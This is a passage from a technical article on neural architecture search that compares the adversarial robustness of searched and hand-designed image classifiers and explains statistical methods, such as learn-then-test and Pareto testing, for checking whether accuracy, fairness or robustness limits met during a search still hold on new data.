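| MORAS-SH | FGSM | PGD-100 | 85.6% | 52.6% |
| ARNAS | PGD-7 | AutoAttack | 85.9% | 52.7% |

The results in the last column cannot be ranked against each other because the attacks and training differ. For example, ResNet-18 scored 51.9 percent under PGD-20 in the MORAS-SH experiments but 45.9 percent in the ARNAS experiments.

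On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, ARNAS scored 50 percent under the FGSM attack, 22 points ahead of a hand-made WideResNet. Ou and colleagues cite this as evidence that searched networks can be robust on harder tasks. But under PGD-20, a stronger attack, ARNAS scored 21.5 percent and the WideResNet scored 24.8 percent.

### Architecture without adversarial training

To isolate the effect of architecture, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared hand-made and searched networks that had only ordinary training. The searches had optimized accuracy, some alongside hardware costs, but not robustness. These were some of the results on CIFAR-10, with a 10-step PGD:

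| Network | Design | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | by hand | 93.5% | 52.4% | 24.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | by hand | 94.7% | 53.5% | 26.2% |
| DARTS | search | 97.0% | 58.5% | 7.1% |
| NSGA-Net | search | 96.9% | 66.1% | 11.1% |
| ProxylessNAS | search | 97.9% | 51.7% | 3.2% |

Most of the searched networks looked more robust under FGSM, but all of them were far less robust under PGD. On ImageNet, the best hand-designed network in the main comparison was the most robust under both attacks.

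To test whether the search space or the search was at fault, the team then built networks from random cells in the space DARTS had searched. These networks averaged 14.5 percent accuracy under PGD, about twice the DARTS figure, but their clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower. Searching for accuracy had therefore produced less robust designs than random selection did, much as the more effective searches for fraud detectors found less fair ones than random search did. Combining several small random networks raised accuracy under PGD to 21.7 percent but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.8 points.

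Larger networks were more robust, up to a point. In the EfficientNet family, PGD accuracy on ImageNet (counting an answer as right if the correct category was in the network's top five) rose from 8 percent with 5 million weights to 17 percent with 19 million, then fell to 9 percent with 30 million. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that adding weights alone stops helping at around 20 to 25 million. However, they kept the image size fixed, whereas EfficientNet's designers had enlarged the images along with the network. None of these networks would be much use against an attacker, since even the best hand-designed one on CIFAR-10 misclassified nearly three quarters of attacked images.

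### Testing a whole search space

Two groups tested every network in the public set of 15,625 small architectures that MO-ASHA also searched, 6,466 of which are distinct, for adversarial robustness. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) covers these networks after ordinary training. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) lists the attacks as FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and one that needs no gradients. The results varied widely with architecture, and *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* concludes that careful design can substantially improve robustness.

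Wu and colleagues then trained all 6,466 adversarially, three times on each of three image sets, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. They measured how well one ranking of the networks predicts another, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. For the ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the correlations were:

| Ranking used as the predictor | Correlation |
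|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

A team that plans to use adversarial training would therefore learn little from attacking ordinarily trained networks with PGD. In this space, clean accuracy is a far better guide.

The benchmark also shows that adding robustness as a search criterion contributes little here. The team ran three search methods 100 times each, scoring candidates on either clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD attack.

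| Search method | PGD accuracy, search scored on clean images | PGD accuracy, search scored on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| Evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% |

The most robust network in the space scored 48.2 percent, so local search on clean accuracy came within half a point of it. Scoring on PGD instead raised robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Architecture still matters a lot, since accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40 to 70 percent, but a search for clean accuracy already finds nearly all of the benefit. Wu and colleagues add that the two rankings differ more among the top networks, where a search has to make its final choice. The space is also small and repeats one cell throughout, so results from it don't measure what ARNAS gains from varying the design between early and late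 layers.

### What survived stronger tests

Ou and colleagues gave earlier networks the same adversarial training as ARNAS and tested them with AutoAttack. P-DARTS, which was found by searching a conventional space for accuracy alone, is a useful baseline.

| Network | Searched for robustness? | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DARTS | no | 85.4% | 59.1% | 48.5% |
| RobNet-free | yes | 85.0% | 59.2% | 48.6% |
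| RACL | yes | 84.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| AdvRush | yes | 85.6% | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| NADAR | yes | 86.2% | 60.5% | 50.4% |
| DSRNA | yes | 80.9% | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | yes | 90.6% | 81.3% | 16.0% |

All the architectures searched for robustness except ABanditNAS-10 beat ResNet-18's 43.2 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. P-DARTS, whose search objective did not include robustness, also beat ResNet-18, by 5 points. Only NADAR beat P-DARTS by more than 1 point, so most of the advantage over ResNet-18 was available without searching for robustness.

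Searched networks show even less advantage over large hand-made networks. In *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) enlarged AdvRush and RACL until they used about as much arithmetic as WRN-28-10, a standard WideResNet. They also tested a large RobNet. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 scored 51.7 percent, AdvRush 52.9, RACL 51.4 and RobNet 47.5. At the next size up, AdvRush and RACL led by 0.7 and 0.3 points but used nearly twice as much arithmetic as the WideResNet.

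Even these small leads may be overstated. Wang and colleagues report that they made the attacked images to fool the WideResNet and then reused them on the other networks. Images made to fool one network usually fool others less often.

### Does a small network lose robustness first?

Yue, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search*, searched for networks that are accurate, robust and small. The outer loop of their method, E2RNAS, uses the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) to reduce the validation loss and the number of weights. Robustness enters only through adversarial training in the inner loop and has no score of its own. The size objective needs a lower limit, because without one the search chose mostly operations with no weights, and the network's clean error rose from 4.2 to 8.3 percent.

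The team narrowed both the finished networks and DARTS networks to several sizes, then measured their accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a mild PGD attack that could change each colour value by at most 2.

| Weights | E2RNAS, clean | E2RNAS, PGD | DARTS, clean | DARTS, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | 96.4% | 10.2% | 97.4% | 6.6% |
| 2.1 million | 95.8% | 9.6% | 97.3% | 5.4% |
| 1.0–1.1 million | 95.1% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 3.9% |
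| 0.4 million | 94.0% | 6.8% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Here, shrinking the networks did reduce robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. From the largest size to the smallest, the DARTS network lost 0.5 points of clean accuracy but more than half of its robust accuracy. The E2RNAS network lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy and a third of its robust accuracy. On SVHN, however, shrinking E2RNAS from 3.4 to 1.1 million weights left clean accuracy unchanged and raised PGD accuracy from 44 to 55 percent.

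The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are so low because the final training apparently used only unaltered images. Adversarial training during the search helped little. At about 2.1 million weights, it raised accuracy under PGD by 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

In their HERCULES survey, Gambella and colleagues argue that robustness consistently requires larger networks. For example, WRN-28-10 has 3.27 times as many weights as ResNet-18 and about 5 percent higher robust accuracy. They suggest that future networks could switch on extra parts for robustness only when an input needs them. They also warn that the confidence scores many adaptive networks use for such decisions are unreliable even without an attacker.

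Adversarially trained networks give less support to the idea that robustness declines before clean accuracy as networks shrink. In tests by Liu and colleagues, MobileNetV2, which had a fifth as many weights as ResNet-18, scored 6.9 points lower on clean accuracy and 3.7 points lower under PGD-100, relative drops of about 8 and 7 percent. Among the WideResNets that Wang and colleagues tested, going from 267 million weights to 36.5 million lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 points.

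Wang and colleagues report that compression can improve robustness. Their search removes parts of a large network, and the search's reward multiplies relative robust accuracy by C × (2 − C), where C measures how much the search has removed. Raising C from 0.5 to 0.6 increases that factor by 12 percent, enough to offset a relative loss of about 11 percent in robust accuracy. The search cut WRN-28-10 to about half its weights, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.7 to 57.7 percent.

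That result needs an independent test, because the attacked images came from the original network. Another reason is that the compressed network's accuracy under PGD fell by less than a point when the permitted change rose from 4 to 16. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the most robust network's accuracy fell from 69 to 48 percent when the permitted change rose from 3 to 8.

The answer also depends on how the designer measures size. ARNAS has 4.5 million weights and is more robust than ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million. It would easily meet a storage limit, but its 1.27 billion operations per image could make it exceed a latency limit.

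## Whether a limit met in the search holds on new data

A network that meets a size limit in the search will still meet it on new data, but it may no longer meet a limit on accuracy, fairness or robustness, because the search tends to pick candidates whose validation scores overstate how well they perform on new data.

Suppose a parcel company wants the fastest network that misreads at most 10 percent of addresses, and the search measures errors on 1,000 validation parcels. A network with a true error rate of 10.5 percent has about a 33 percent chance of scoring 10 percent or less on that sample. The chance is 17 percent at a true rate of 11 percent and 3 percent at 12 percent. Suppose also that the search has found six networks with true rates from 10.5 to 13 percent, in steps of half a point, and all six are faster than any network whose true rate meets the limit. If their scores were independent,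 at least one of the six would appear to meet the limit about half the time, and the search would then choose a network that exceeds it. The chance would be lower if the networks tended to misread the same parcels, but not below 33 percent.

As with predicted latency, the winner will usually be close to the limit, where a small measurement error can change whether it passes. The company can check latency by timing the finalists on the device, but it needs new labelled parcels to recheck an error rate.

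This kind of selection, known as overtuning, also affects searches with a single criterion. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed published searches to measure how often they replaced a setting with one that scored better on validation data but worse on test data. Among runs where tuning had found a noticeable improvement, about 60 percent had no overtuning, but about 10 percent ended with a setting worse than the first one tried. Overtuning was more likely on small datasets and less likely with repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data.

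### An optimistic front and a pessimistic one

When a search returns a Pareto front, new data can change which candidates belong on it. In this invented example, a search returns three classifiers, scored on precision and recall.

| Classifier | Validation precision | Validation recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 85% | 42% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 72% | 55% |
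| C | 70% | 80% | 74% | 75% |

No classifier dominates another on the validation data, but C dominates B on the test data. If a researcher drops B and reports the hypervolume of A and C, the search looks better than it was, because a user could easily have chosen B from its validation scores.

Feurer and colleagues therefore compute two fronts from the test scores of the returned candidates. The optimistic front contains the candidates that no other returned candidate dominates, here A and C. The pessimistic front contains those that do not dominate any other, here A and B. With a reference point of zero precision and zero recall, the hypervolume is 0.66 on the validation data, 0.60 for the optimistic front and 0.45 for the pessimistic one. They call the difference between the last two, 0.15, the approximation gap. The gap is zero if no returned candidate dominates another on the test data.

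They measured the gap for a random forest and a linear classifier, using random search to tune both for precision and recall. The data were 1,000 German credit records, of which 600 served for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. These are the hypervolumes after different numbers of trials:

| Model | Trials | Validation | Optimistic test | Pessimistic test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
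| Random forest | 50 | 0.5660 | 0.5833 | 0.5651 | 0.0181 |
| Random forest | 100 | 0.6357 | 0.6128 | 0.5972 | 0.0156 |
| Random forest | 200 | 0.6426 | 0.6272 | 0.6060 | 0.0212 |
| Random forest | 500 | 0.6563 | 0.6382 | 0.5721 | 0.0661 |
| Linear | 50 | 0.5804 | 0.5989 | 0.5970 | 0.0009 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.5943 | 0.5798 | 0.5628 | 0.0170 |
| Linear | 200 | 0.6330 | 0.5994 | 0.5860 | 0.0134 |
| Linear | 500 | 0.6340 | 0.5918 | 0.5641 | 0.0277 |

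The validation hypervolume can only rise as a search tries more candidates, but the test values can fall. Between 200 and 500 trials, the forest's validation hypervolume rose from 0.6426 to 0.6563, while its pessimistic test value fell from 0.6060 to 0.5721. The optimistic value rose, so the extra trials found some better forests, but they also added forests that looked good on the validation data and were worse on the test data. A user would have had no way to tell the two groups apart. For the linear model, going from 50 to 500 trials raised the validation hypervolume by 0.054 and lowered both test values.

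The two fronts also give a cautious way to compare models. One model counts as better only if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one. The linear model wins after 50 trials and the forest after 200, but after 500 the comparison is undecided. (Feurer and colleagues also call it undecided after 100 trials, although by their published figures the forest wins there, with 0.5972 against 0.5798.)

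These results come from one small dataset, which Feurer and colleagues chose partly because results on it vary a lot. About 30 percent of the records are positive, so the test set has around 60 of them, and one record can change recall by 1.7 percentage points. They list many datasets, repeated runs, cross-validation and trade-offs between fairness and accuracy as future work. The experiment shows that the gap exists but gives little idea of how large it usually is.

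### Fairness on data the network has not seen

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in the inner loop. The researchers trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and added a penalty for treating men and women differently. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, so it can look fair on them even if it is unfair on other images. The researchers therefore also tried computing the penalty on a held-out validation set.

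They measured fairness by the gap between men and women in AUC, a score that is 1 when a network ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, and 0.5 when it guesses. Averaged over the five conditions, the gaps were:

| Penalty on the held-out set | Gap on that set | Gap on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Difference in training loss between the groups | 0.010 | 0.062 |
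| Equalized odds | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact (ratio of positive predictions) | 0.008 | 0.054 |

All three penalties widened the average AUC gap on the test set, which Cherepanova and colleagues attribute to overfitting the held-out set. But the gap also grew slightly on the held-out set. Their second explanation, that the penalties are poor proxies for the AUC gap, fits these figures at least as well. The test set had only 234 images, and the gap shrank for some individual conditions.

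Their face recognition experiment is a clearer case of fairness that did not hold on new data. Training pushes photographs of different people apart by a set margin, and the team increased that margin for women. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on validation photographs but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on test photographs. The people in the validation photographs were also in the training set, but none of the people in the test photographs were.

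An outer loop that selects among finished networks has much less room to overfit a held-out set than gradient descent, which can adjust millions of weights to fit that set. A differentiable search that adjusts the architecture by gradient descent on the validation data falls between the two. If the finished networks were equally good and their measurement errors independent and normally distributed, the best-scoring of 20 would look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, and the best-scoring of 500 about 3.0. For the parcel company, that is roughly two or three percentage points, enough for the chosen network to break a limit it seemed to meet, but not enough to make a useless network look excellent.

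With enough data, a fairness advantage found during the search can persist on new data. The fraud detectors that Cruz and colleagues selected on validation data kept a large fairness advantage on test data. Their data included so many honest applicants that the fairness measure probably had little sampling error. But the fitness included no limit on unfairness, so the study doesn't show how often a model that narrowly met such a limit in the search would also meet it on new data.

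Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, compared methods that turn personal records into sets of numbers for other models to use. For each method, they looked for settings that kept the gap in positive predictions between groups within a limit on validation data. Four of the six existing methods could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data for the same task.

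Their own method keeps a tenth of the training data for one final test. It computes a confidence interval for the gap and returns the model only if the whole interval is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not try another model on the same data, because each extra attempt would raise the chance of passing by luck. Over 20 training runs at each limit, the method stayed within the limit at least 90 percent of the time, as requested, and returned a model at least 90 percent of the time.

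### Testing the candidates on fresh data

A team that wants to test many candidates can do so if it accounts for their number. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain how, using a framework called learn-then-test. They apply it mainly to settings that a team adjusts after training, such as decision thresholds, but the list of candidates can come from any search. The steps are:

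1. Fix the list of K candidates, the limit α and the acceptable risk of a mistake δ. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true error rate is above α. This is the null hypothesis, which the data must contradict before the candidate can pass.
3. Measure the candidate's error rate r on n fresh cases, meaning cases that played no part in training or in the search.
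4. Turn r into a p-value, which limits how likely such a low rate would be if the null hypothesis were true.
5. Pass the candidate if its p-value is at most δ/K. Dividing by K is the Bonferroni correction.
6. Choose freely among the candidates that pass, for example by taking the fastest.

One formula for the p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent measurements between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its true value:

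- p = exp(−2n(α − r)²) if r is below α, and p = 1 otherwise

The correction works because each candidate that breaks the limit has at most a δ/K chance of passing. At most K candidates break the limit, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. With 95 percent confidence, every candidate that passed meets the limit, so the guarantee holds whichever one step 6 chooses.

For the parcel company, α is 0.10 and n is 1,000. If it tests a single network, it needs exp(−2,000 × (0.10 − r)²) ≤ 0.05, so r must be at least 0.0387 below the limit, which makes the highest r that passes about 6.1 percent. If it tests 20 networks, the p-value must be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the highest r that passes falls to about 4.5 percent.

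Hoeffding's bound is stricter than it needs to be here, since it applies to any measurement between 0 and 1. Farzaneh and Simeone note that exact binomial probabilities give a more powerful test when each case is simply right or wrong. The highest observed error rates that would pass are:

| Networks tested | Fresh cases | Hoeffding's bound | Exact binomial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 8.4% |
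| 20 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 7.3% | 8.7% |

This protection also causes good candidates to fail. With 20 networks and 1,000 cases, a network with a true error rate of 9 percent meets the limit but has only about a 3 percent chance of passing the exact test. If no network passes, the company has to collect more data or relax the limit, because it can't keep testing new networks on the same parcels without counting those tests too.

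Checking a limit on the gap between groups takes even more data, because each group supplies only part of the sample. Suppose the error rates of two groups may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the new data contain 500 people from each group. If both error rates are near 10 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. Even if only one candidate is tested, its observed gap would have to be about 2 points or less to pass at 95 percent confidence.

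Farzaneh and Simeone compared learn-then-test with ordinary selection on a set of clothing photographs, with 12 candidate settings and a 20 percent limit on error. Over 100 random splits of the data, ordinary selection broke the limit in 53 percent of splits and learn-then-test in 3 percent, when up to 20 percent of splits were allowed to. The 53 percent figure is puzzling, because in the one run they describe in full, with 10,000 fresh images, the lowest observed error was about 16 percent and both methods would have chosen the same setting. With samples of that size, ordinary selection should rarely break the limit. In another experiment, which compressed data while requiring it to keep a minimum amount of information about the answer, ordinary selection missed the minimum in 27 percent of trials and learn-then-test in 7 percent, when up to 10 percent were allowed to.

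### Testing along the Pareto front

When there is more than one limit, the null hypothesis is that a candidate breaks at least one of them. The p-value for this hypothesis is the largest of the p-values for the separate limits, so a candidate has to pass the test for every limit, but the p-value needs no further correction for the number of limits.

Settings selected without testing every limit can break the untested ones. Farzaneh and Simeone tuned a program that allocates a mobile network's capacity, with a limit on the average delay for each of two classes of users. When they tested only one class's limit, the selected settings broke the other class's limit in 83 or 87 percent of runs, depending on which class was tested. Testing both limits together kept the delays largely within both.

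For that joint test they used Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced in 2023. It avoids dividing δ by the number of candidates:

1. Split the fresh data into two parts.
2. Use one part to estimate the Pareto front, and discard the dominated candidates.
3. Still using that part, rank the remaining candidates from most to least likely to meet the limits.
4. On the other part, test the candidates in that order, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. The candidates before the failure have passed.

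The procedure stops at the first failed test, so it can accept a candidate that breaks a limit only if the first such candidate in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, however many candidates come after it. The order must not depend on the data used for the final tests.

Splitting the data reduces the gain from Pareto testing. If the parcel company tests on 500 parcels and uses the other 500 for ranking, Hoeffding's bound requires an error rate of at most about 4.5 percent, the same as the Bonferroni correction for 20 networks on all 1,000. With 500 networks, Bonferroni would require 3.2 percent, while Pareto testing would still require 4.5. The company can avoid the split by ranking the networks by their validation scores from the search, which it already has. It can then test on all 1,000 fresh parcels, and the highest error rate at which a network passes rises to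 6.1 percent.

The ranking affects how many candidates pass. Suppose five networks, in ranked order, have observed error rates of 3.0, 4.1, 5.5, 6.6 and 5.9 percent on the 1,000 parcels. The first three pass and the fourth fails, so the company never tests the fifth, although 5.9 percent would have been low enough. The order runs from the safest network to the riskiest, and the riskier ones here are usually faster, so stopping early tends to leave the company with a slower network.

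### When the new data are different

All these tests assume that the fresh cases come from the same distribution as those the system will handle in use. The conformal filter for hardware-aware searches could adjust its margin as candidates changed because it kept receiving true rewards. A team that has deployed a network often gets no such feedback until someone labels new cases.

Suppose a network that reads addresses on parcels misreads 4 percent of printed ones and 22 percent of handwritten ones. If a tenth of the parcels are handwritten, its overall error rate is 5.8 percent, and it would pass the single-network test if it scored the same on 1,000 new parcels. If the handwritten share later rises to 40 percent, the error rate rises to 11.2 percent and breaks the limit, though the network has not changed. Testing on more parcels from the original mix would only have measured the 5.8 percent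 more precisely.

Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts as an open problem. The company can set a separate limit for handwritten addresses if it expects their share to grow, or it can test the network again on recent parcels. Each test carries its own risk of error, so if the company tests every month and wants 95 percent confidence for the whole year, it has to divide the 5 percent risk of error among the twelve tests.
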